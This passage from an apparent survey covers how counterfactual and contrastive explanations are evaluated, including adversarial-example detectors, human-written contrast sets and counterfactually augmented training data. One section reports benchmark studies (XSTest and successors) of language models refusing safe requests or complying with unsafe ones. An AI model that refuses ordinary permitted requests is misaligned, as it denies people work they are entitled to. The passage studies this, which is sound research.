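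REVISE changed the most labels and had the smallest Euclidean pixel distance, but its margin was negative. Like adversarial examples, its results usually received the target label without resembling the target class. PCG changed almost as many labels and had by far the highest margin.

Some of PCG's advantage follows from the choice of measures. Zaher and colleagues computed the robust distance with a different network from the one that guided the search, but robust networks tend to respond to similar features. PCG was the only method designed to keep changes to those features small. With an ordinary network's features, its lead over RSGD-C was much narrower, at 0.53 compared with 0.65. Unlike the other methods, PCG also starts from a real example of the target class, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the distance measure. None of these figures comes from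 people labelling the results, which would be the most direct test of whether the results are adversarial.

The robust distance also affects what an example can reveal about a classifier. If an ordinary classifier relies on a faint texture, PCG will tend to change the label in a different, more visible way.

### Why realistic examples can still be adversarial

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) argues that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie outside the data distribution, so a realistic contrastive example should show a meaningful change. This reasonably explains adversarial examples made by invisible changes to pixels, but classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs, and Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among images that their data-generating process could produce.

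In the loan example, a generative model trained on real applications would never produce an applicant with 1.4 pets. But it learns only which applicants occur, not which ones repay, so it could easily produce the one with €28,000 and three pets, whom the classifier wrongly approves.

When they introduced C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested that counterfactual explanations don't fool a classifier in the usual sense, because people must make a real effort to act on them. But looking after two more pets, for example, takes effort and doesn't help someone repay a loan. Pawelczyk and colleagues also later proved that C-CHVAE can solve the same problem as the NAE attack, which counts against their suggestion too.

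Training a separate generative model on each correct label can help distinguish adversarial examples from correctly labelled ones. If the model for 3s produces only genuine 3s, any output that the classifier labels 8 is an adversarial example. If we instead search the model for 8s for the output closest to the original 3, and the classifier labels that output 8, the label is correct. Both conclusions depend on how faithful the generative models are, particularly near the true boundary, where there may be few real examples to learn from.

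## Checking whether a contrastive example is out-of-distribution or adversarial

Restricting a search to realistic inputs doesn't guarantee a good contrastive example, so researchers also need to check the results. The most common check is target-class validity, the share of generated examples to which the classifier gives the intended new label. In the loan example, three of the five possible results count as successes because the classifier approves them: the correctly approved applicant (F), the applicant with 1.4 pets (C), and the applicant with three pets who would default (D). The measure uses only the classifier's label, so a search that returned only C and D would score 100 per cent.

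*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines for using individual measures of counterfactual explanations, beyond checking validity. Some researchers report realism separately from validity. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for instance, defines validity by the classifier's label and measures plausibility by how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the example. Separate figures may not show how many examples are both valid and realistic. If 80 per cent get the new label and 80 per cent are realistic, anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent could be both.

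### Distributional validity

Howell, Quint and Yu (2023) proposed a stricter measure called distributional validity. A generated example counts only if the classifier gives it the intended label, it lies within the data distribution, and that label is correct. Of the five results in the loan example, only F qualifies.

A program can check the first condition by running the classifier, but it can't check the other two directly because nobody knows the exact data distribution and a newly generated input has no recorded label. Howell, Quint and Yu therefore use two detectors as substitutes, one for out-of-distribution inputs and one for adversarial inputs. They accept an example if the classifier gives it the intended label and neither detector rejects it.

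The adversarial detector is the less reliable substitute because it checks for traces that attacks tend to leave in a network's internal representations, rather than determining the correct label. A classifier can mislabel an input that has no such traces.

### Four detectors

Howell, Quint and Yu's detectors work in four different ways, but each scores an input and compares the score with a threshold. Researchers often set this threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs pass.

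The likelihood-ratio detector uses generative models that assign a probability to each input. A single such model is unreliable. For example, some models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem with bacterial DNA. A sequence from a familiar class got a higher probability than one from an unfamiliar class only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The probabilities depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, which does little to identify its class.

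Ren and colleagues correct for this with a second model trained on randomly altered copies of the data, in which typically 10 to 20 per cent of the letters or pixel values are selected for random replacement. The alterations destroy the distinctive patterns but preserve general background statistics. The detector's score is log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*), where *p* is the first model's probability and *p*₀ is the second's. Any background contribution shared by both terms cancels out. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this does not fully solve the problem, because the user still has to discover the background statistics and train a model of them.

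ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), uses the classifier's own confidence to detect out-of-distribution images. It divides the scores for all labels by a large number, such as 1,000, before converting them to probabilities. The highest probability then depends almost entirely on the top score's average lead over the others. ODIN also changes the input slightly in the direction that raises this probability, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In one test, the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images passed. Without these two steps, 34.7 per cent of images from another collection also passed, compared with 4.3 per cent with them.

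The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal representation is from the nearest class average, relative to how much representations usually vary in that direction. A difference of 5 units is small where the standard deviation is 10, but large where it is 1. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combines these distances across a network's layers, with weights learned from validation examples, to detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 images passed, the detector flagged 95.8 per cent of adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

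The fourth detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours, the data around it are like a line, with dimension 1. If the number quadruples, they are like a surface, with dimension 2. An adversarial example just outside the data may have neighbours from several parts of the data, which raises the estimate. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal point and an adversarial point with equally many neighbours at the same average distance. The dimension is about 1.53 around the normal point and 4.36 around the adversarial one.

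Ma and colleagues estimate local intrinsic dimensionality at each layer, then train a simple classifier to separate adversarial examples from normal and noisy images. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that the measure was ineffective for adversarial examples created using a different network. A detector that recognises one kind of attack may therefore miss errors that arise in other ways, such as during a search for contrastive examples.

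### The experiment on handwritten digits

Howell, Quint and Yu tested their measure on MNIST with two classifiers, a small network and the larger ResNet18. They generated examples with activation maximisation, xGEMs and CDeepEx, and ran each method with both a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a GAN.

When measured with the likelihood-ratio and Mahalanobis detectors, distributional validity was sometimes far lower than target-class validity for the same examples. Activation maximisation with a VAE on the small network had a target-class validity of 1.00 but a distributional validity of 0.02, so every example got the intended label but the detectors rejected almost all of them. For xGEMs with a GAN on ResNet18, the figures were 0.95 and 0.78, so about four in five of the examples that got the intended label also passed both detectors.

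The low score for activation maximisation is plausible because its search continues far past the boundary. But these two results come from different search methods, generative models and classifiers, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

### Why ODIN reversed the results

Using ODIN as the out-of-distribution detector reversed this result. ODIN assumes that nearby inputs have the same label, which is often false for contrastive examples because a good one lies close to the decision boundary.

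ODIN's score is a poor measure of realism near the boundary, even without the small change to the input. The lender uses two labels, so applicant F, who is exactly at the threshold, gets the lowest score possible for an approved applicant. The unrealistic applicant with five million pets gets an extremely high score.

With ten digits, a tie between the top two scores affects only one of the nine leads that ODIN averages, so the bias is weaker. But the change to the input can then alter the label, although Liang and colleagues assume in their analysis that it is too small to do so. At a high temperature (the number that divides the scores), the change raises the top score relative to the average of all the scores, not relative to the second-highest score. If the second-highest score rises faster than the top one, the input can cross the boundary, and the detector may then measure confidence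 in a different label from the one under test.

The likelihood-ratio detector avoids this bias because it doesn't use the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector may have a milder form of it. If a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest average, a boundary point is equally far from two class averages, so its distance to each is at least half the distance between them. Whether the detector rejects such a point depends on how widely ordinary inputs spread around their own class average.

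### How far the detectors can be trusted

Detector errors can change a distributional validity score considerably. Suppose each of the two detectors passes 95 per cent of valid examples and their errors are independent. A perfect generator would score about 0.90. If 5 per cent of invalid examples pass both detectors, a measured score of 0.78 implies that about 86 per cent of the examples are valid. If half of the invalid examples pass both, the same score implies about 70 per cent.

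Out-of-distribution detectors could have much higher error rates on contrastive examples than on standard tests, which usually compare very different collections of images. Liang and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which they trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and treated images from the other 20 as out-of-distribution. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of images from the 80 training classes also accepted 81 per cent of images from the other 20. Contrastive examples from a good generative model are also likely to resemble the training data closely.

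A detector has its own decision boundary, and a small change can move an input across it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that such changes can make detectors accept out-of-distribution inputs or reject ordinary ones. A search that includes a detector in its objective could therefore find inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

Even accurate detectors may pass realistic examples that the classifier gets wrong, such as the applicant with €28,000 and three pets. The definition of distributional validity excludes this applicant, but a detector that flags unusual representations won't necessarily do so.

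The experiment also covers only one simple dataset. MNIST digits are small, centred and mostly black, so generative models can imitate them well, and the scores may not carry over to photographs or loan applications. But digits are easy to read, so a researcher could check the detectors by asking people to label a sample of the examples the detectors accept and reject.

### Scores based on autoencoders and a second classifier

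IM1 is the name that Van Looveren and Klaise gave to the ratio of autoencoder errors in their prototype experiments. Their second score, IM2, compares the new-class autoencoder with one trained on every class:

IM2 = ‖*A*ₙ(*x′*) − *A*(*x′*)‖² / ‖*x′*‖₁

Here *A*ₙ(*x′*) and *A*(*x′*) are the two reconstructions, and ‖*x′*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. Lower is better for both scores. In one of their examples, a 5 altered so that the classifier labelled it 3 still looked like a 5 and had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A clearer change from one digit to another scored 1.04 and 0.12.

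Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that these scores can mislead in several ways. An almost completely black image got a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, probably because both autoencoders can easily reproduce an image with little content. Very small changes can also get good IM1 scores, even when the autoencoders don't preserve them. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) gives examples where the two scores disagree, with the less realistic of two images getting the better IM1 score and the more realistic one getting the better IM2 score.

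The range of the pixel values also affects the IM2 score. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digits with pixels running from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1, and trained new autoencoders for each range. Within each range, the most realistic method had the best (lowest) score. But its score with the 0 to 1 range was nearly three times as high as a worse method's score with the −0.5 to 0.5 range, so comparing scores from papers that used different ranges could make the worse method look better.

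The oracle score is the share of examples to which a second, separately trained classifier gives the same label as the first, calculated only over examples that changed the first classifier's label. It is meant to separate adversarial changes, which often work on only one network, from real changes from one digit to another, which should change the label both networks give. The score tests whether the new label is correct more directly than a detector does.

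The next table gives their results for photographs of faces, where the goal was to change whether the classifier detected makeup. FID is computed like the robust FID used to test PCG, but with features from an ordinary network. Lower is again better.

| Method | Labels changed | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 96% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
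| Prototype-guided search | 81% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Generative network | 99% | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues judged the generative network's images to be the most realistic by eye, but IM1 and IM2 gave all the methods nearly the same scores and ranked the network last. FID and the oracle score ranked it first. On handwritten digits, however, FID gave better scores to the less realistic images from Wachter and colleagues' search, so it isn't reliable on its own either.

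The comparison between the methods is not entirely fair, because the generative method explained a different classifier, which could also generate images. The oracle score can also fail to detect adversarial examples, because some of them fool several networks and two classifiers trained on the same data can learn the same mistake. For example, if both lenders' classifiers count pets in an applicant's favour, both will approve the applicant with three pets.

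When images have several labels, a separate classifier for each label can show what else changed. Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score measures how much each classifier's predicted probabilities differ between the original and the altered image. They tested it on a version of MNIST in which a few pixels in the top-left corner, not the digit, determine the label. The score correctly showed that the generative method changed only those pixels, while the other two methods also altered the digit. The score works only for labelled features.

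### Connection to correctly classified data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, require a contrastive example to be connected to real data. They call an example justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training example and the classifier predicts the same label all along the path. An unjustified example lies in an isolated region where the classifier predicts that label but which contains no correctly classified training data.

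In practice, they approximate the path by a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next. To look for pockets near an input, they first find the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label. They draw random points from a ball centered on the input, with a radius equal to the distance to that example. They keep the points that the classifier gives the example's label, and group the ones connected by chains. They then search farther out to see whether each group connects to any other correctly classified training example.

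They applied this test to two simple datasets and to data on criminal reoffending and Boston house prices. Most of the classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They also tested a support vector machine on the house-price data. The table's second column gives the share of test inputs with unjustified examples nearby. The other columns give the share of justified results from three search methods, counting only inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby contrastive examples were unjustified.

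| Data | Inputs at risk | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Growing Spheres looks for the closest contrastive example, and LORE tries to change few features. HCLS looks for the example with the most confident new label within a distance limit, so it may skip small pockets near the boundary. On the reoffending data, most inputs had unjustified examples nearby, but the searches seldom returned one. The risk of getting an unjustified example therefore exists but is smaller than the second column alone suggests.

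Being connected to training data is also a much weaker requirement than being in-distribution. All applicants the lender's classifier approves are on the same side of a straight boundary, so a path connects each of them to a correctly approved applicant. The applicants with 1.4, three and five million pets are therefore all justified. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression can't have unjustified examples, and that their early experiments suggest adversarial examples are usually justified too. Their test detects isolated pockets, but it can't distinguish C or D from F.

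The test would also be hard to use on images. Random points around a photograph would mostly look like the same photograph with noise, and finding a narrow connecting path through thousands of dimensions could require impractically many points. Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data for later work.

### Human judgements and newer measures

For images, the simplest way to find the correct label is to ask people what they see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* illustrates this with a classifier that detects smiles. In a "true" counterfactual explanation, the mouth changes so that the person is now smiling, while in a "false" one, the classifier's label changes but the person still isn't smiling. An observer can tell these apart without knowing how the classifier works.

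Researchers seldom test counterfactual explanations with people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that only 7 per cent of more than 100 methods for generating them had undergone user tests. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that evaluations of altered images have mainly measured how small the changes are and how realistic the images look.

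*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) replaces human judges with vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. It also reports standard measures, including the flip rate (the share of changed labels), and warns that FID can make results look too good because an altered photograph shares most of its pixels with the original. A vision-language model may be harder to fool than the classifier under test because the search did not target it, but its answers still need checking against people's.

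Recent user studies suggest that automatic scores don't reliably reflect what people value. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked participants to rate explanations from three datasets. The ratings generally correlated weakly with standard measures, and the correlations varied greatly between datasets. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a pilot with 20 people and a two-day study with 41 people on credit applications. They argue that evaluations should allow for how much effort each change would take a particular person, which ordinary distance measures ignore.

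However, people can rate an explanation highly even when the classifier's label for the contrastive example is wrong. Advice to get two more pets is clear and realistic, but following it would still lead the lender to approve someone who defaults. To check the labels of altered digits, a researcher can show people the images without the classifier's answers and ask which digit each one shows. People can only guess whether a loan applicant would repay, so checking those labels would require lending to similar applicants and waiting to see whether they repay.

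## Contrast sets written by people to test and train language classifiers

Most of the methods so far change an input until the classifier's label changes, and someone must then check whether the new label is correct. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead have people who know the task write the changes without consulting any model. The result is a contrast set, a group of small changes to one test input, most of which change its correct label. Because a contrast set samples the true boundary, a classifier's answers to it can show where the model's boundary differs from the true one.

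### Gaps in ordinary test data

Contrast sets are a remedy for tests that a classifier can pass by using shortcuts. The habits of the people who write a dataset's examples shape both the training data and the test data. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples. A classifier can therefore rule out entailment whenever one of these words appears, without comparing the two sentences, and this shortcut will raise its score on an ordinary test.

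A small edit to a test example changes the correct answer but leaves most of the wording in place, including any words that act as shortcuts. A classifier that relies on those words will tend to give the same answer as before.

### A local boundary for text

Sentences do not form a continuous space, so there is no surface between one sentence and the next. Gardner and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a boundary as a division of all inputs into labels. The local boundary around an input *x* is then the set

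{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε}

Here *y′* is the correct label of *x′*, *d* is a measure of distance and ε is a limit on it. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which *y′* differs from the label of *x*. In practice the researchers rely on experts, rather than a formula for *d*, to judge which changes are small but meaningful and to choose which to write.

One contrast set comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a classifier sees two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. The original sentence, which is true, says that one photograph shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face. One edit changes the dogs to cats, another changes two dogs to three, and a third changes similar colours to different ones. A fourth keeps the sentence and replaces a photograph. Each edit makes the sentence false.

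A classifier that always answered "false" would get four of these five inputs right. Gardner and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a classifier gets every input right, including the original.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Most of the figures below are percentages of correct answers, but the scores for DROP and Quoref include partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

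| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
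| DROP | Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often events happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 5 to 26 points. Consistency was lower still, partly because it requires a classifier to label every example in a set correctly. A classifier with 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors would do so for 64 per cent of sets of two but only 33 per cent of sets of five. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore rescores some of these results with a measure of consistency relative to a model's accuracy.

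Each set of film reviews contains one original review and one edited review with the opposite label. Given the two accuracies, consistency had to be between about 78 and 84 per cent. The actual figure was at the bottom of that range, so the classifier hardly ever got both reviews wrong. When it got only one wrong, it gave both the same label, so the edit had crossed the true boundary but not the model boundary. This is result E in the loan example, the applicant who would now repay but whom the classifier still rejects. A search that stops when the classifier's label changes cannot return such a case.

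The parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, did something similar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right only 17.3 per cent of the time, when it would have done so about 30 per cent of the time if its errors on the two versions had been independent. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. The same parser design had scored 95.7 per cent on a standard test of sentence structure.

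Edited examples might be harder or less clear than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had written. They scored lower on the edited versions, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref, but very little of its drops on the other three datasets.

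Sorting the edits by type also shows where a model is weak. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step but only 47.3 when an edit changed the order of events.

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours, or about a person-week. Examples for the sentence-structure task took much longer, 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed a suitable change and the annotator had to mark up the new structure by hand.

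### What a contrast set can establish

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An attacker looks for a change that alters the model's label but not the correct one, while the writer of a contrast set looks for a change that alters the correct label. An attacker also needs a particular model, whereas Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process. People who can see a model's answers tend to collect failures peculiar to that model, which makes the set less informative about the task.

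A failure on a contrast set proves that the model's boundary is in the wrong place near that input, but success doesn't prove that it is in the right place, because nobody can write and label every nearby input. Suppose an expert's contrast set for the rejected loan applicant with €28,000 and one pet contains only the same applicant with €29,000. The lender's classifier labels both correctly, so its consistency is 100 per cent, even though its boundary slopes the wrong way. Adding an applicant with €29,000 and no pets would expose the mistake. A consistency score is therefore an upper limit on how well the model's boundary agrees with the true one, and how close the score is to the true figure depends on whether the writers thought of the right changes.

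### Contrast sets made by programs

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) generates new questions by splitting a question into reasoning steps and altering the steps. On DROP, one model scored 83.5 on the ordinary questions but 54.8 on the generated ones. Some of the apparent failures came from bad questions. Another model scored 49.9 on all the generated questions but 58.1 on those that had passed a check.

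Language models can write the edits too, but they may write easy ones. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), classifiers often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test set. The paper suggests using such sets to find roughly where a classifier is weak, and then asking people to write harder examples there.

A contrast set needs accurate labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Native speakers do not always agree with the intended answer. The paper uses 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgements each, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. Checking such pairs with language models is cheap, but, as the title states, it makes the test easier for language models. The checkers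 are similar to the models under test, so they may approve the pairs that such models find easy.

For logic questions, a program can supply the label. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) turns each question into symbols, alters one symbol and uses a solver to compute whether the answer has changed. A language model then translates the altered version back into ordinary language. The solver guarantees the label for the symbolic version, but that label is only guaranteed for the translated question if the translation is faithful.

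### Newer language models

The table's scores for the ten datasets come from 2019 and 2020 models, most of them trained separately for each task, so they don't show what current language models can do. On some tests of this kind, even models that are now old score almost perfectly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) used a contrastive translation test in which the right pronoun depends on an earlier sentence. A 2018 system had scored 72 per cent on this test, and GPT-4o scored 97 per cent when prompted to reason.

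Contrast sets detect classifiers that keep the same answer when an edit should change it. A classifier that does well on them may still change its answer when an edit should make no difference, and testing with paraphrases can reveal this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. It was −0.51 among smaller models, because a weak model can be consistently wrong.

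### Where a model starts refusing

A language model that either answers or refuses a request is in effect a classifier with two labels. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of requests to find where refusals begin. It contains 250 safe requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe requests made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as how to kill a person. The safe requests come in ten types, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

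Both halves are necessary because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the safe requests. The results for five model versions from 2023 illustrate this.

| Model | Safe requests refused in full | Safe requests refused in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
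| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B without safety instructions has the best figures in the table, but it complied with even the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe requests, so its boundary was much closer to the true one. Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 24 of 25 requests about safe contexts such as video games, and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Words like "kill" correspond to pets in the loan example.

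Two results from 2026 repeat the pattern. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The trained model refused 3.6 per cent of XSTest's safe requests but only 17 per cent of the unsafe ones, down from 59 per cent before training. It can therefore have handled both an unsafe request and its safe counterpart correctly in at most 17 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that the model treated the unsafe requests as outside its training domain. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a model that refused none of the safe requests and about 59 per cent of the unsafe ones. That model answered roughly four in ten requests it should have refused, though the paper presents the result as good calibration.

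XSTest scores also do not reliably predict how models handle other requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared several models' XSTest scores with their wrong refusals on newly generated harmless requests and found a weak negative correlation of −0.16. Across the newer tests, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. This suggests that the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Wrong refusals were most common for requests about hate and discrimination (16.3 per cent) and sensitive history or politics (13.3 per cent), and rare for illegal activities (3.3 per cent).

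Other researchers have extended the method. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe requests of twelve types, and adds multi-turn conversations. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) criticizes such tests for scoring each request separately, which measures the rate of wrong refusals but not whether a small change of wording would reverse one. It therefore tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent.

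*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) finds that models are most likely to refuse harmless requests whose internal representations lie near the boundary with harmful ones. It uses this finding to select requests for reducing such refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models to respect such a boundary and tests them on held-out pairs, with 1,539 requests on each side. It reports the refusal rate for each side separately, so a model cannot appear to improve merely by refusing less.

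### Training on edited pairs

Training a classifier on edited examples that expose its shortcuts might remove those shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested this with film reviews and SNLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid online workers to rewrite reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The workers produced 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

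In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one, although both words describe a film's genre, not its quality. The workers had no reason to remove these words, so each appeared equally often with both labels in the paired data and no longer predicted either.

The next table compares classifiers trained on about 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions. The linear classifier is a support vector machine that uses word counts, and BERT is a pretrained language model.

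| Test data | Linear, originals | Linear, pairs | BERT, originals | BERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are unsurprising, because the training data also included edited reviews. The last three rows are better evidence, since nobody had edited those texts. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on these three datasets, and training on pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On ordinary film reviews, the two classifiers in the table lost a little accuracy, but the other three gained.

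*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers a causal explanation. Suppose the label depends on a feature *x*₁, such as the opinion a review expresses. A second feature *x*₂, such as genre, is correlated with *x*₁ only because they share a common cause. A linear classifier given the exact value of *x*₁ puts no weight on *x*₂. But a network represents a review's meaning imperfectly, which is like adding noise to *x*₁, and the classifier then puts some weight on *x*₂. If every coefficient and variance in the paper's formulas is 1, the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 without noise, and 0.6 and 0.2 with noise of variance 1. Editing *x*₁ while leaving *x*₂ unchanged breaks the correlation between *x*₂ and the label, so *x*₂ gets no weight even when *x*₁ is noisy.

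They tested the idea by replacing words in the original training reviews with random ones. If the words that people edited carry the real cause of the label, replacing them should lower accuracy most on unfamiliar data. For a linear classifier, replacing these words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. With BERT, replacing the other words lowered accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points instead of raising it as predicted, but replacing the edited words lowered it by 31.4 points.

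### A null result on sentence pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such benefit for sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on three datasets: 8,300 SNLI examples that included the workers' edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals the workers had edited. They tested each version on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from ten sources.

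Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. A likely reason is that a small edit repeats most of the original sentence. The ordinary examples contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the set with edits.

Models trained with the edits did worse than either of the others on a diagnostic test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. In SNLI, including the 1,700 originals, words such as "no" and "not" are associated with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association.

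### Edits that cover too few features

Joshi and He (2021) explain both results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise says that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. A model can learn from this pair that the verb matters. But the word "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the model also learns to ignore it. The model may then fail when someone changes "two" to "three".

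In Joshi and He's mathematical version, some features are robust, meaning that their relation to the label never changes, and others are spurious. Editing all the robust features produces the ideal linear model. Editing only some of them makes the rest look spurious, which can be worse than using no edits. Let *m* be the edited features' share of the robust signal. They state that edits do harm when *m* is below about 0.77, but their stated assumptions give an error of 1/6 without edits and (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)) with them, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Partial edits can do harm with either threshold.

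To test this on real data, they sorted the workers' edits to SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy on edited examples of four types.

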